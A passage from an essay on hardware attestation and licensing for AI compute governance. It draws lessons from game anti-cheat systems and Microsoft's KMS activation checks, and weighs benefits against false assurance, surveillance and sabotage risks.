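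Claims soon spread online that players could bypass the new check. Techopedia's *Call of Duty's Big Anti-Cheat Battle* reports Activision's reply that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. Some cheaters had got past the earlier TPM checks. According to PC Gamer, Activision said it banned 97% of the cheaters it caught within 30 minutes. This figure excludes cheaters it never caught.

Other cheaters moved to hardware that the TPM does not measure. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes cards that plug into a PC and read the game's memory directly, while posing as a harmless part such as a network card. The PC can start exactly the approved software and produce an accurate quote while the card reads its memory. Riot's Mohamed reported that a flaw in many modern motherboards had helped such cheats, and that Riot would require affected players to update their firmware.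 PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* reports that in May 2026 Riot blocked most of the cards that posed as disk drives, and put their price at $6,000.

Most players can't afford to spend $6,000 on cheating, but for an AI company that is 2.5% of the price of a server with eight $30,000 accelerators. The games are therefore evidence that TPM checks can raise an attacker's costs, but costs of this size would not stop a company with billions of dollars at stake.

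Game companies also have advantages that a regulator may lack. Players need the company's servers, so the company can exclude a PC that fails attestation. An accelerator can train a model without contacting the regulator, unless its manufacturer has built it to require a licence. Game companies can also watch how people play, update their software frequently and sue cheaters. Epic Games, which requires TPMs for some Fortnite players, recently took legal action against a player who had cheated and attacked its servers.

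A regulator could usefully copy how Activision treats PCs that fail attestation. The company acknowledges that some honest players fail because of faulty hardware or firmware, including certain versions of AMD's firmware TPM, and it restricts players who fail rather than banning them. If an AI server failed attestation, the regulator could inspect it or issue a smaller licence before anyone shut it down.

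### Microsoft and pirated activations

Large organisations often activate Windows through their own servers, using Microsoft's Key Management Service (KMS). Pirates imitate these servers. In 2026, Microsoft announced KMS Hardware-Secured, which uses TPM attestation to help verify that an activation server is running on trusted hardware. According to Notebookcheck, the server has to prove its hardware identity and show that nobody has altered the platform.

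The check applies to the activation server's TPM, not the TPM in each user's PC. It can stop a fake server only if Windows on the PC rejects any activation that lacks the proof, much as an accelerator must refuse to run without a signed licence response.

Microsoft planned to begin with readiness messages in August 2026 and to make the check mandatory only with the next release of Windows Server, so it is too early to say how pirates will respond. According to TechSpot, the check could end piracy through fake online KMS servers, but pirates already have other methods. Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack* (2025) reported that when Microsoft blocked a method called KMS38 in November 2025, the developers of a free activation tool told users to switch to two other methods that still worked. One of them, TSforge, does not need a KMS server. Even if the TPM check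 proves unbreakable, pirates will be able to avoid it easily for as long as a free alternative works.

An AI licence has the same weakness if it covers only some of the ways to get computing power. A company could get around it without tampering with its licensed accelerators, by buying smuggled ones or using older chips that never had the mechanism.

### The case for imperfect hardware

Petrie and Aarne argue that a guarantee is useful if it makes violations difficult and risky enough to change an owner's decision. Their comparison to the Biological Weapons Convention counts against this argument. They say the convention made secret violations more difficult through impromptu inspections, but it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

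The evidence from games is better. Cheats cost more and worked less often where defences were stronger, though no defence was perfect. Early deployment would also reveal practical problems, such as faulty firmware, before governments relied on the hardware for a treaty. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of their own design may have to be less secure and support only simpler rules.

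Imperfect hardware may also be better than the available alternatives. CNAS argues that US chip export controls are so broad because the government cannot tell who has the chips after export or how they use them. If location checks caught even some smuggling, the government might be able to narrow its restrictions. CNAS would introduce simple mechanisms like location checks first, and fund more research before relying on hardware for higher-stakes uses.

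### False assurance, surveillance and sabotage

A weak guarantee can be worse than none if people trust it too much. Suppose a regulator relies on TPM reports and cuts its inspections from 300 servers to 30. If the owner can forge the reports and has altered 1% of its servers, the regulator's chance of finding an altered server falls from 95% to 26%. A government that relaxed its export controls because of a location check would be taking a similar risk, and could not easily recover the exported chips.

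The surveillance risk depends on what the rules require owners to report. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption device with a back door that let officials read private data. A standard TPM has no such back door and sends nothing by itself. But with a register of keys and frequent quotes, a regulator would know how many servers a company had, what they ran and when they restarted. A government could later expand these reports for purposes the owners never agreed to.

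Sabotage becomes a greater danger as the hardware gains more control over the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant a back door that disables chips on a signal or introduces subtle errors into their work. They compare the errors to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. If chips need a licence to run, an attacker could use a simpler method and take the regulator's signing service offline, which would stop each chip when its licence ran out. Longer licences would better protect owners from such an outage, but would also give cheats more time. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

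A TPM that only signs reports can do little damage if it fails, and it works best against covert adversaries, who have a reason to fear inspection. A TPM-based licence that can stop a country's accelerators is a much more valuable target for sabotage, and it offers little protection against a state willing to break it openly. The case for early deployment is therefore strongest for reports, provided regulators keep inspecting as if the reports might be false.
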